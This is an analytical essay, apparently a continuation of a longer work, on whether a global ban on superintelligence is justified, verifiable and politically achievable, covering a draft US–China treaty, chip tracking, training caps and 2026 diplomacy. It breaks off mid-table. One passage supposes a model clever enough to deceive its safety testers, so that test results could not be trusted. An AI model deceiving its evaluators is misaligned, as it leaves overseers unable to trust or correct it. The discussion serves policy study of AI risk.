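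Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is consistent with his earlier view, since he had already written in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should give more weight to speed. When he posted the paper online, he said he had planned to analyse the question from the viewpoint of future generations too, but had left this for later work "which might never get done". In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion without answering for it. He also objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He says an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, would probably reject the whole idea. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

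### The sick, the poor and the researchers

A delay would harm some people more than others. Bostrom points out that an old or seriously ill person may not live through even a short delay, and that someone in misery has less to lose and more to gain from a risky launch. If policy should give extra weight to the worst off, these differences favour launching earlier. The same reasoning applies to poorer countries. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average.

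This is a serious objection to a long ban, and it is uncomfortable that most of the people calling for one are neither poor nor dying. But the objection assumes that the benefits would reach the poor, and Bostrom leaves aside which countries would gain most. People in poor countries would also share fully in any catastrophe, though they have almost no influence over the American and Chinese companies that might cause it. A ban would be easier to defend to them if it gave them access to the permitted kinds of AI, which Scher and colleagues suggest as an incentive for joining their treaty.

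Under a ban, researchers would lose some of their freedom. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece against the 2025 Statement, describes creating superintelligent "mind children" as a cosmic duty. Few people share that belief, but one can value open inquiry without it. Governments that suppress research are often protecting themselves, and they can't know what discoveries they have prevented. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

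Freedom of research does not include the freedom to endanger other people, and a ban on very large training runs restricts it no more than the rules on handling dangerous viruses do. A ban on studying better algorithms is harder to justify, because it would stop people from developing and publishing ideas, even if they could never afford to train a frontier model. Its supporters need to show that limits on training would fail without it.

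### What would the extra time buy?

A delay reduces the risk only if people use it well. Amodei, who dismisses the pause proposed in 2023 as premature, calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had another year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability. The public would also have more time to decide how to use the technology. By the calculation above, cutting the risk by 1.5 percentage points is enough to justify a two-year delay, so anyone who shares his estimate of 10–25% should find one easy to support.

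His argument about 2023 overlooks that governments could have used the time to set up a regulator or start tracking chips, neither of which required better models. Scher and colleagues add that each year of inaction spreads more AI hardware around the world and makes later monitoring harder. Next year's models will also always be more informative to study than this year's, so that can't be a sufficient reason to wait. Amodei has to show that the models have now reached the right stage, and the Hugging Face attack is decent evidence that they have.

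Bostrom recommends moving quickly until a developer has a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety researchers could then test the actual system and use its abilities to help them. He expects rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, then diminishing returns, so the best pause in his model often lasts between a few months and a few years. An earlier ban would use up people's patience before the period when safety work is most productive.

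The plan depends on someone recognising the right point to pause and stopping there. Scher and colleagues object that no reliable method predicts when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. Häggström adds that testing becomes circular if a model is clever enough to deceive its testers, because they can trust the results only if they already trust the model. Christiano fears that somebody might steal a very powerful system while a company is trying to delay its release. He therefore wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now", he said of this work, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These objections make it dangerous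 to rely on having time near the end, though they don't refute Bostrom's claim that time is most useful then.

Others think a year or two would be much too short. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. One hope for a shorter pause is that AI could do the alignment research. They argue that this would require either early systems that are already trustworthy or a way to get useful work out of systems that aren't. They expect neither, though they accept that a far more cautious industry might succeed.

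On the website for their book, in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose waiting to build superintelligence until biotechnology has produced researchers intelligent enough to get it right on the first attempt. If this means genetically engineering children, they would have to be born and grow up first, and many people now alive would die in the meantime. The wait is still worthwhile if extinction is almost certain otherwise, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but it would leave people now alive worse off if the risk is 10%.

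### Must enforcement be oppressive?

Bostrom lists a shift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong, because enforcing it would require a strong control apparatus. His vulnerable world hypothesis of 2019 suggests when such control might be necessary. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn and supposes that one is black, meaning it would devastate any civilisation that hadn't greatly strengthened its policing or international government. If almost anyone could use the invention to destroy a city, states might have to watch everyone all the time. He imagines people wearing "freedom tags", collars with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend this, and warns that such powers could protect despots from rebellion.

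Whether a ban on superintelligence would need anything similar depends on how many people could build it. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, another page on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban imposed now need be no more invasive than controls on nuclear weapons, because frontier training requires huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could monitor data centres without monitoring people's homes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further than this suggests, requiring any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. This would affect some universities and ordinary businesses as well as the frontier developers.

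Governments would also have to monitor more places as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to shrink to less than one chip within three years to remain equally strict. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters say is "certainly not morally desirable". Their solution is to restrict research into better algorithms, which would take some privacy from researchers but preserve the general public's. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

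Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They answer that continuing the race is riskier, because as few as one to ten people could control an obedient superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. This is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to those who doubt it is near, since they would be accepting new police powers now to prevent a tyranny that may never come. Their proposed safeguards, including narrow legal authority and shared international control, would help with both fears.

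The danger grows with the length of the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares say that stopping AI forever would probably require draconian control over people's thoughts and activities, and they oppose it. A time limit would help, but governments might keep extending it. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are always too healthy to need a cure soon, each new group of them may prefer to extend the ban and leave the risk to its successors.

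Force against other countries is harder to defend than inspections at home. The draft treaty starts with diplomacy and sanctions, but it would let members escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a forbidden project, which could include sabotage or military attack. A country may use force to defend itself against a grave threat, but an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. A government would have to weigh those deaths against the deaths from AI. To justify an attack, it would also need strong evidence that the project was close to success, and it would have to have no peaceful way to stop it.

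### Can there be a duty to do the impossible?

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. If no ban could ever work, governments have no duty to impose one. But being unwilling to act doesn't remove a duty. A debtor who has the money but refuses to pay still ought to pay, and a government that could join a treaty can't excuse itself by pointing to its own lack of political will.

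An imperfect ban could still be worth having. If it delayed superintelligence by three years before someone evaded it, and the world used those years to cut the risk by more than about two percentage points, it would have saved lives even by the most demanding standard in the table above.

Other governments' unwillingness is a better excuse, because no country can impose a worldwide ban alone. It may even be wrong for one country to do its part. Suppose an editor asks the best-qualified professor to review a book. He could easily finish on time but knows he will keep putting it off. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but he should probably decline, because if he accepts, nobody will review the book. A government could make a similar mistake by halting its own developers when it knows no one else will follow. Its duty is to press for an agreement and to take the steps that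 would be worthwhile even if the others never joined. The early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan, which consist of transparency and confidence-building between states, seem to meet that standard.

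## Could a ban be verified and enforced?

Plans for enforcing a ban start with chips because they are the one input to a frontier model that inspectors can count. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled staff, but anyone can copy data and algorithms in seconds, and staff carry their knowledge in their heads. Chips are physical objects that a developer has to buy, house and power.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

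Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI chips. TSMC needs machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds those. AI chips also require high-speed memory, and two or three companies dominate that market.

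Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty describes this supply chain, believe that only two or three plants run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) proposed going to about three factories and tracking everything that leaves them, while admitting that the number was speculative. China also has an emerging chip industry, so inspectors would have more factories to watch over time, some of them in a country that other parties might suspect of cheating.

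Large data centres are hard to hide. Researchers measure their size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of these chips needs 70 megawatts to run them, plus more for cooling. It needs substations and large transmission lines, and it gives off a lot of heat, all of which satellites can detect. Companies also tend to announce their biggest projects.

Smaller sites would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Scher and Thiergart were less confident in an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They thought searching for secret data centres might work above about 50,000 chips, but they did not want a treaty to depend on it, partly because a satellite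 image can't easily distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. They recommended tracking each chip from the factory instead, so that inspectors wouldn't need to search for buildings.

### The draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would put a council in charge of enforcement, with only the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would keep registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits on training.

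| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

A developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to hand over its training code and data beforehand and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site, and either could refuse permission.

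The cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the cap. The treaty would therefore push new training well below the frontier instead of freezing it there. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose compute because developers can measure it before training, and they left a wide margin.

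To make the cap enforceable, each country would have 120 days to move all clusters larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register the chips' type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had supervised its destruction. But owners could keep their hardware and continue running existing models on it, so existing chatbots would remain available.

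The drafters expect governments to find clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within 10 days and those above 100 within 100 days. They allow up to two years for the smallest clusters, which suggests that the treaty's own 120-day deadline is unrealistic for them.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Members could not normally sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, which would give reluctant governments a reason to join.

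The limits on research cover more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could feasibly keep in touch with that many people, but it would be much harder to prove that none of them is working on a forbidden idea, and Scher called this one of the plan's weak points.

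A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The draft treaty would allow up to 20 of these a year in any one country, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and by promising whistleblowers protection and asylum. A negotiator who distrusted the other side would still want to remove that veto.

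Governments accused of a violation would have five days to explain themselves. If the council found against them, it could demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the offending data centre, which would carry the dangers described in the previous section. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

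Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, early tracking of chips and research on verification. The two governments would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate binding limits and test ways of monitoring them. Once the treaty was in force, its members would work on making superintelligence safe, and eventually build it. A gradual start is easier to agree to, but it would leave governments with more chips to track down.

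### How long would a forbidden training run take?

The limits on chips and on training are meant to work together. The time that a training run takes is

t = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the number of operations in the run, N the number of chips, p the operations each chip can perform per second, and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Take the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the 16 H100s that someone could own without registering them. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision the treaty uses as its standard, and a well-run cluster might achieve half of that. The run would then take 126 million seconds, or four years. With less precise arithmetic the chips work twice as fast and the run takes two years, which is the figure that Scher and colleagues give.

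A model that took two years to train would be out of date before it was finished. But the protection depends on finding the larger clusters. At the faster speed, 100 hidden chips would reach the cap in 117 days, 1,000 in twelve days, and 100,000 in under three hours. The drafters set the cap below the level at which they expect danger, so crossing it wouldn't by itself produce anything dangerous. Still, 1,000 hidden chips running for two years could perform about 60 times the permitted number of operations.

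The cap also weakens as algorithms improve, because the treaty counts operations and a better algorithm gets more out of each one. The table shows the effect of the threefold yearly gain mentioned in the previous section.

| Years after the treaty starts | Operations that a run at the cap would be worth with today's algorithms | Time for 16 chips to match a model trained at the cap today |
|---|---|---|
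| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 27 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |

After one year, a training run at the cap would already be as effective as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3. The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately for 30 days, and the council could make the change permanent. But a lower cap is only useful if inspectors can also detect smaller clusters, which they struggle to find.

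The treaty's limits on research would slow this decline. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, but suppose it is a thousand times the cap with today's algorithms. Sixteen chips would then need 2,000 years. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the same chips could do the job in two years after log(1,000)/log(g) years of progress. That is a little over six years if efficiency triples annually, and 26 years if the restrictions slow its growth to 30% a year. How long the chip limits remain effective therefore depends heavily on the research limits, which are the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

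Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. Another jump of that size would use up nearly two years of the treaty's margin, possibly without warning.

### What can inspectors check?

Scher and Thiergart reviewed ways for two rival states to check each other's AI work, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. The cheapest methods are nearly ready, but most of the sophisticated ones need years of work.

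| Method | What it can detect or confirm | Development time, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and physical inspections | Whether declared chips are where their owner says | Under a year |
| Satellite images | Construction of data centres, chip factories and power lines | Under a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That separate groups are not training one large model together | Under a year |
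| Comparing power use with an approved pattern | Whether chips have switched to a different task | Under two years |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Two to four years |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the developer's record of the run is accurate | One to five years |
| Secure monitoring hardware | What a chip is doing, without exposing secrets | Two to five years |

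Inspectors who find a chip still need to know how it is being used, because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. One way to prevent large training runs while allowing existing models to run is to limit the connections between chips. During a large training run, groups of chips must constantly exchange large updates to the model, but groups answering users' questions exchange little data. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. Chatbots would continue to work, and nobody would have to show an inspector any code. Image and video services might suffer, though, and the method could fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

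Inspectors can get more detailed information by repeating part of a training run. The developer keeps a full record of its training, including copies of the model at various stages. Inspectors then rerun a few short segments and compare the results with the record, which takes far less computing power than the full run. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

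Secure hardware might eventually make such access unnecessary. One design puts a monitoring processor beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers could add these boxes to existing chips, but each country would have to be sure the other had not built in a secret weakness. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on governance mechanisms built into chips, and still expected good versions to take two to five years.

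Governments that wanted a ban next year could have one if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Better technology would make the inspections less intrusive and so easier to accept politically, but verification is possible without it. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras, seals and regular visits, and the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile sites under their arms treaties.

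### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has tried for several years to keep its best AI chips out of China but has not fully succeeded. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reported that American prosecutors have brought four cases since 2025 over banned Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total. The agency that polices the trade has a small budget by comparison. If a ban on superintelligence depended on knowing where every large cluster was, it would start with many chips unaccounted for.

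Export controls, however, are harder to enforce than a treaty would be. The American government is now trying to keep chips out of a country whose government wants them. Under the draft treaty, the Chinese police would be looking for the same chips, with access to sales records, electricity data and company staff. The treaty also applies to everyone, so hiding a smuggled chip would be illegal wherever it ended up. But this advantage disappears if the Chinese government joins the treaty and secretly keeps some of the chips.

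American exporters also don't yet have to build tracking into what they sell. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would change this for exported advanced AI chips. Companies could comply through inspections, written assurances or signals that reveal a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster recalled a different reaction from Nvidia's representatives in private: "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster cosponsors the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but the company has a commercial reason to be more pessimistic in public.

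The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 is fairly weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it mentions only "periodic" inspections, which might give an owner time to prepare, and that the government could choose another method and hold no inspections at all. The government would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but these objections follow from the bill's wording. The bill also would not track chips inside the United States, which a ban would have to do.

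Two other bills are moving through Congress alongside it. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But the government still allows sales to China of the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, case by case, so American policy is to keep China behind rather than to cut it off from AI chips.

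These bills might help a future ban by keeping chips in fewer countries and by making companies develop tracking technology. They also antagonise the Chinese government, whose cooperation a ban would need most. Beijing had already condemned the plan to add them to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Scattered training, secret projects and downloaded models

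Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. If this becomes practical, a small data centre may be part of a much larger project, and a rule that exempts small sites becomes less useful. The draft treaty would therefore treat chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and forbid research into training methods that would escape monitoring. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors might have to watch data centres with only a few hundred chips. That would be burdensome, but many of the owners would be universities and ordinary companies with no wish to break the law. The rule would be least reliable against a government that was hiding chips.

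A ban would be hardest to verify and enforce against a state, which can order its police not to look, fund researchers secretly and refuse inspectors access to military sites. Scher and colleagues would even allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive facilities, since armies and intelligence agencies would not accept the ordinary kind. They argue that a large project still needs chips, electricity and hundreds of people, some of whom may fear superintelligence enough to report the project. This is plausible for a project on the scale of today's frontier developers, but less so for a small team looking for a radically more efficient method, or for a country that makes its own chips and can leave some off the register. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist yet, and gave this as a reason to act quickly.

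No government can recall every copy of a model that people have already downloaded, and the draft treaty doesn't try to. It would let people keep using existing models but limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP. That limit should prevent major improvements, although 16 chips could reach it in about ten weeks.

This was reasonable when the drafters wrote it. They judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Sixteen months later, that is much harder to believe. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading developers. A ban that let people run such models freely might also let much of AI research continue, and interviews with human researchers would not reveal it. Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult it would be to monitor what people do with existing models, but they warn that it gets harder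 as models improve. The chip registers would help a little, since running thousands of copies of a model to do research would take a lot of chips.

### How complete must enforcement be?

Most laws are useful even though some people break them, but a ban on superintelligence may be different, because building it even once could be enough to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail that test. It probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving.

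A sensible aim for a ban is to delay anyone who tries to break it for long enough that others can stop them or make the technology safer, since no law can guarantee perfect obedience forever. Scher and Thiergart suggest making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would, and they think weaker measures can be worthwhile in combination. By the calculation in the previous section, even a few years' delay could save lives if the world used the time well.

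Delay also makes cheating easier to catch. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering a secret project in any given year. A project that takes two years has a 49% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the chip limits stretch it to five years, the chance falls to 17%, and over ten years to 3%. Slower projects also have to keep more people quiet for longer.

But these odds are comforting only if few people try. With ten independent five-year projects, the chance that at least one would escape discovery is 84%, so enforcement has to deter most attempts. That should be possible with companies, which need investors, customers and staff. It is harder with states. Only a few could build superintelligence in secret, but each would have to believe that the others were not doing so, and the draft's veto over inspections would make that hard to believe.

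## Would the United States, China and other states agree to a ban?

Inspectors can count chips only in countries that let them in, and as of late 2026 President Trump rejects international control of AI. The US and Chinese presidents could still start negotiating a treaty at any time, so "impossible" is too strong a word for a worldwide ban. People who use it often mean only that the presidents are unwilling to negotiate.

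### Impossible, or only unlikely?

In *Political Feasibility*, the political philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) proposed two tests to separate these claims. An outcome passes the categorical test if someone could bring it about at all. The comparative test ranks outcomes by how likely someone would be to succeed if they tried.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, expresses both tests as probabilities. An outcome O is feasible in the categorical sense if somebody has an available action A for which

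P(O | A) > 0

and its degree of feasibility is the value of P(O | A) for whichever available action gives O the best chance. Hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, reduce the probability to zero. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, institutions and culture, only lower it, and people can sometimes wear them down over time.

A ban on superintelligence passes the categorical test because it would break no law of nature and the basic inspection methods already exist. Lawford-Smith prefers the comparative test because almost anything passes the categorical one.

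Under the comparative test, how feasible something is depends on who is trying to do it. Lawford-Smith points out that Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave, whereas Australia can do little to bring them out. Other people's unwillingness is a soft constraint on what a person can achieve, but the person's own unwillingness doesn't count, just as it doesn't cancel a duty. So Trump's opposition makes a ban less feasible for the prime minister of Norway, but not for Trump himself.

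The difference can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance China would accept a serious American proposal, and a 50% chance the resulting treaty would last long enough to matter. A ban is then 20% feasible for the American president. If the Norwegian prime minister has a 5% chance of persuading the president to make the proposal, a ban is 1% feasible for Norway. American and Norwegian officials could therefore disagree about whether a ban is realistic and both be right, because each is judging what their own government can achieve.

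This way of thinking also implies that a ban isn't feasible just because everyone could stop. Each country could do its part to end world poverty, but Lawford-Smith won't call that outcome feasible on those grounds alone, because a crowd with no way of making joint decisions isn't an agent until somebody organises it. Feasibility can increase, though. A person who speaks no Portuguese can learn it by taking a class, and a government that couldn't verify a ban next month could start registering chips now so that it can verify one later.

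The theory is less helpful when the agent is a whole country. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Senators' reluctance constrains the president, but it is part of the United States' own unwillingness to agree. A claim that a ban is infeasible therefore needs to specify whether it is infeasible for the president, the country or some other agent.

### Can pessimism make itself true?

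In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), the researcher Katja Grace complains that people worried about AI have a "can't do attitude" to slowing it down. She compares them to a friend who responds to a beach invitation by mentioning a package that might arrive and a jacket that needs washing. The same people had spent more than a decade on the ambitious goal of making a godlike machine safe. She says they would have given up in 2005 if they had treated that problem the same way.

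Grace's essay suggests two ways that calling a slowdown impossible could help to make it so, though she doesn't quite make that claim herself. People don't work out the details of a policy they have already dismissed, so it stays vague and easy to dismiss. And a government that expects its rivals to race has more reason to race itself. In one of her simple models of the competition, each side does best by copying the other, so expectations alone can decide the result.

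There is some evidence for the first effect, since the draft treaty and the two bills came only after more people had started to take the idea seriously. Something similar happened with ozone-depleting chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years, then said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. Claims that a ban is impossible deserve particular suspicion when they come from companies that would lose money from it, including frontier developers.

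But pessimism about getting a ban explains little about the position of the most important government, the United States. Trump said of AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He doesn't say that he wants a ban but thinks it unachievable, so more optimism among campaigners wouldn't directly change his position. Pessimism also doesn't always prevent action. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and the warning helped build support for a treaty to prevent their spread.

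Grace's argument therefore applies best to people who want a ban but don't ask for one because they expect others to refuse. Their silence may make refusal more likely. Overconfidence is also risky, because a government that halts its developers because it believes others are about to follow may find that they aren't.

### What governments want

On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for independent evaluation and for mandatory testing before deployment, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories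 did not propose a ban, although such an institution could one day administer one.

The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the Netherlands, but not the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Dutch signature matters because makers of advanced chips everywhere depend on the Dutch company ASML.

The next day UN secretary-general António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute. Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", Xinhua reported. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. They called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

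France followed in November with its own declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its first commitment is that policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The French government wants more oversight, but President Macron had also told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models. If they did, a future ban would have to cover more developers.

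Even modest UN proposals on AI divide governments. On 25 November a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Russia had drafted the resolution. The United States and the European Union both objected. The EU already regulates AI heavily, so the vote is poor evidence of how many countries oppose rules, but it does show that they will argue about who should write them.

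### The United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed on some steps short of a ban. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that after a three-day summit in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned a separate dialogue on AI for November. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A hotline is a normal first step for rivals, though it doesn't guarantee a treaty.

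The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader understanding on safety, and said that the two had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Negotiators of a ban would have to define what they wanted to forbid. They would also need another term for it, because the leaders had agreed in September to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, according to the White House (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

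The United States and China publicly take different positions. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg quoted Trump telling leaders there that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His opposition may have limits, since he had told Reuters earlier that month that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China.

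In 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, is asking for coordination while the American president refuses global rules. This complicates the common American argument that a ban is pointless because China would never agree. But Xi has asked for much less than a ban, and he risks little by calling for cooperation while Washington is likely to refuse. Doing so also helps China present itself as the responsible power. In July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

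Making an offer is the obvious way to find out whether Xi means it. China might welcome a ban that held both countries in place, because its best models are some months behind America's and the ban would stop the United States from building superintelligence first. But Chinese officials might also see the ban as a way to make the American lead permanent, especially if the export controls stayed. The American government tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improved relationship. American negotiators would probably have to give up some of those controls to get a ban.

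### Voters

Majorities in several polls favour strong restrictions, although the size of the majority depends on the question. The Future of Life Institute's figure for the United States is 64%. In a similar British poll, conducted by YouGov for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% supported a law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI. In the same poll, 87% supported a much easier policy, a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

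Balanced wording lowers the figures somewhat. After the 2023 pause letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities described the pause more neutrally and still found 51% in favour and 25% against. But none of these pollsters told respondents that a ban might delay a cure for their illness or let China take the lead, and opponents would make both points repeatedly in a real campaign.

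People who agree in a poll may still base their vote on issues other than AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, and the Future of Life Institute published a statement headed "The pro-human movement is winning". According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, AI decided few races, but groups campaigning for AI safety did well and strong legislation became much more likely. Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds majorities in both houses to override him. The new Congress can hold hearings and set conditions on spending, but it can't negotiate a treaty with China.

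### Earlier prohibitions

States have agreed to forbid useful or dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

| Prohibition | How visible was the activity? | How useful was it? | Who enforced the rule? | Main violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (treaty of 1972) | Barely, since the same laboratories can make vaccines | Little on a battlefield, because germs are slow and hard to control | No inspectors; states could complain to the UN Security Council | A vast secret Soviet programme |
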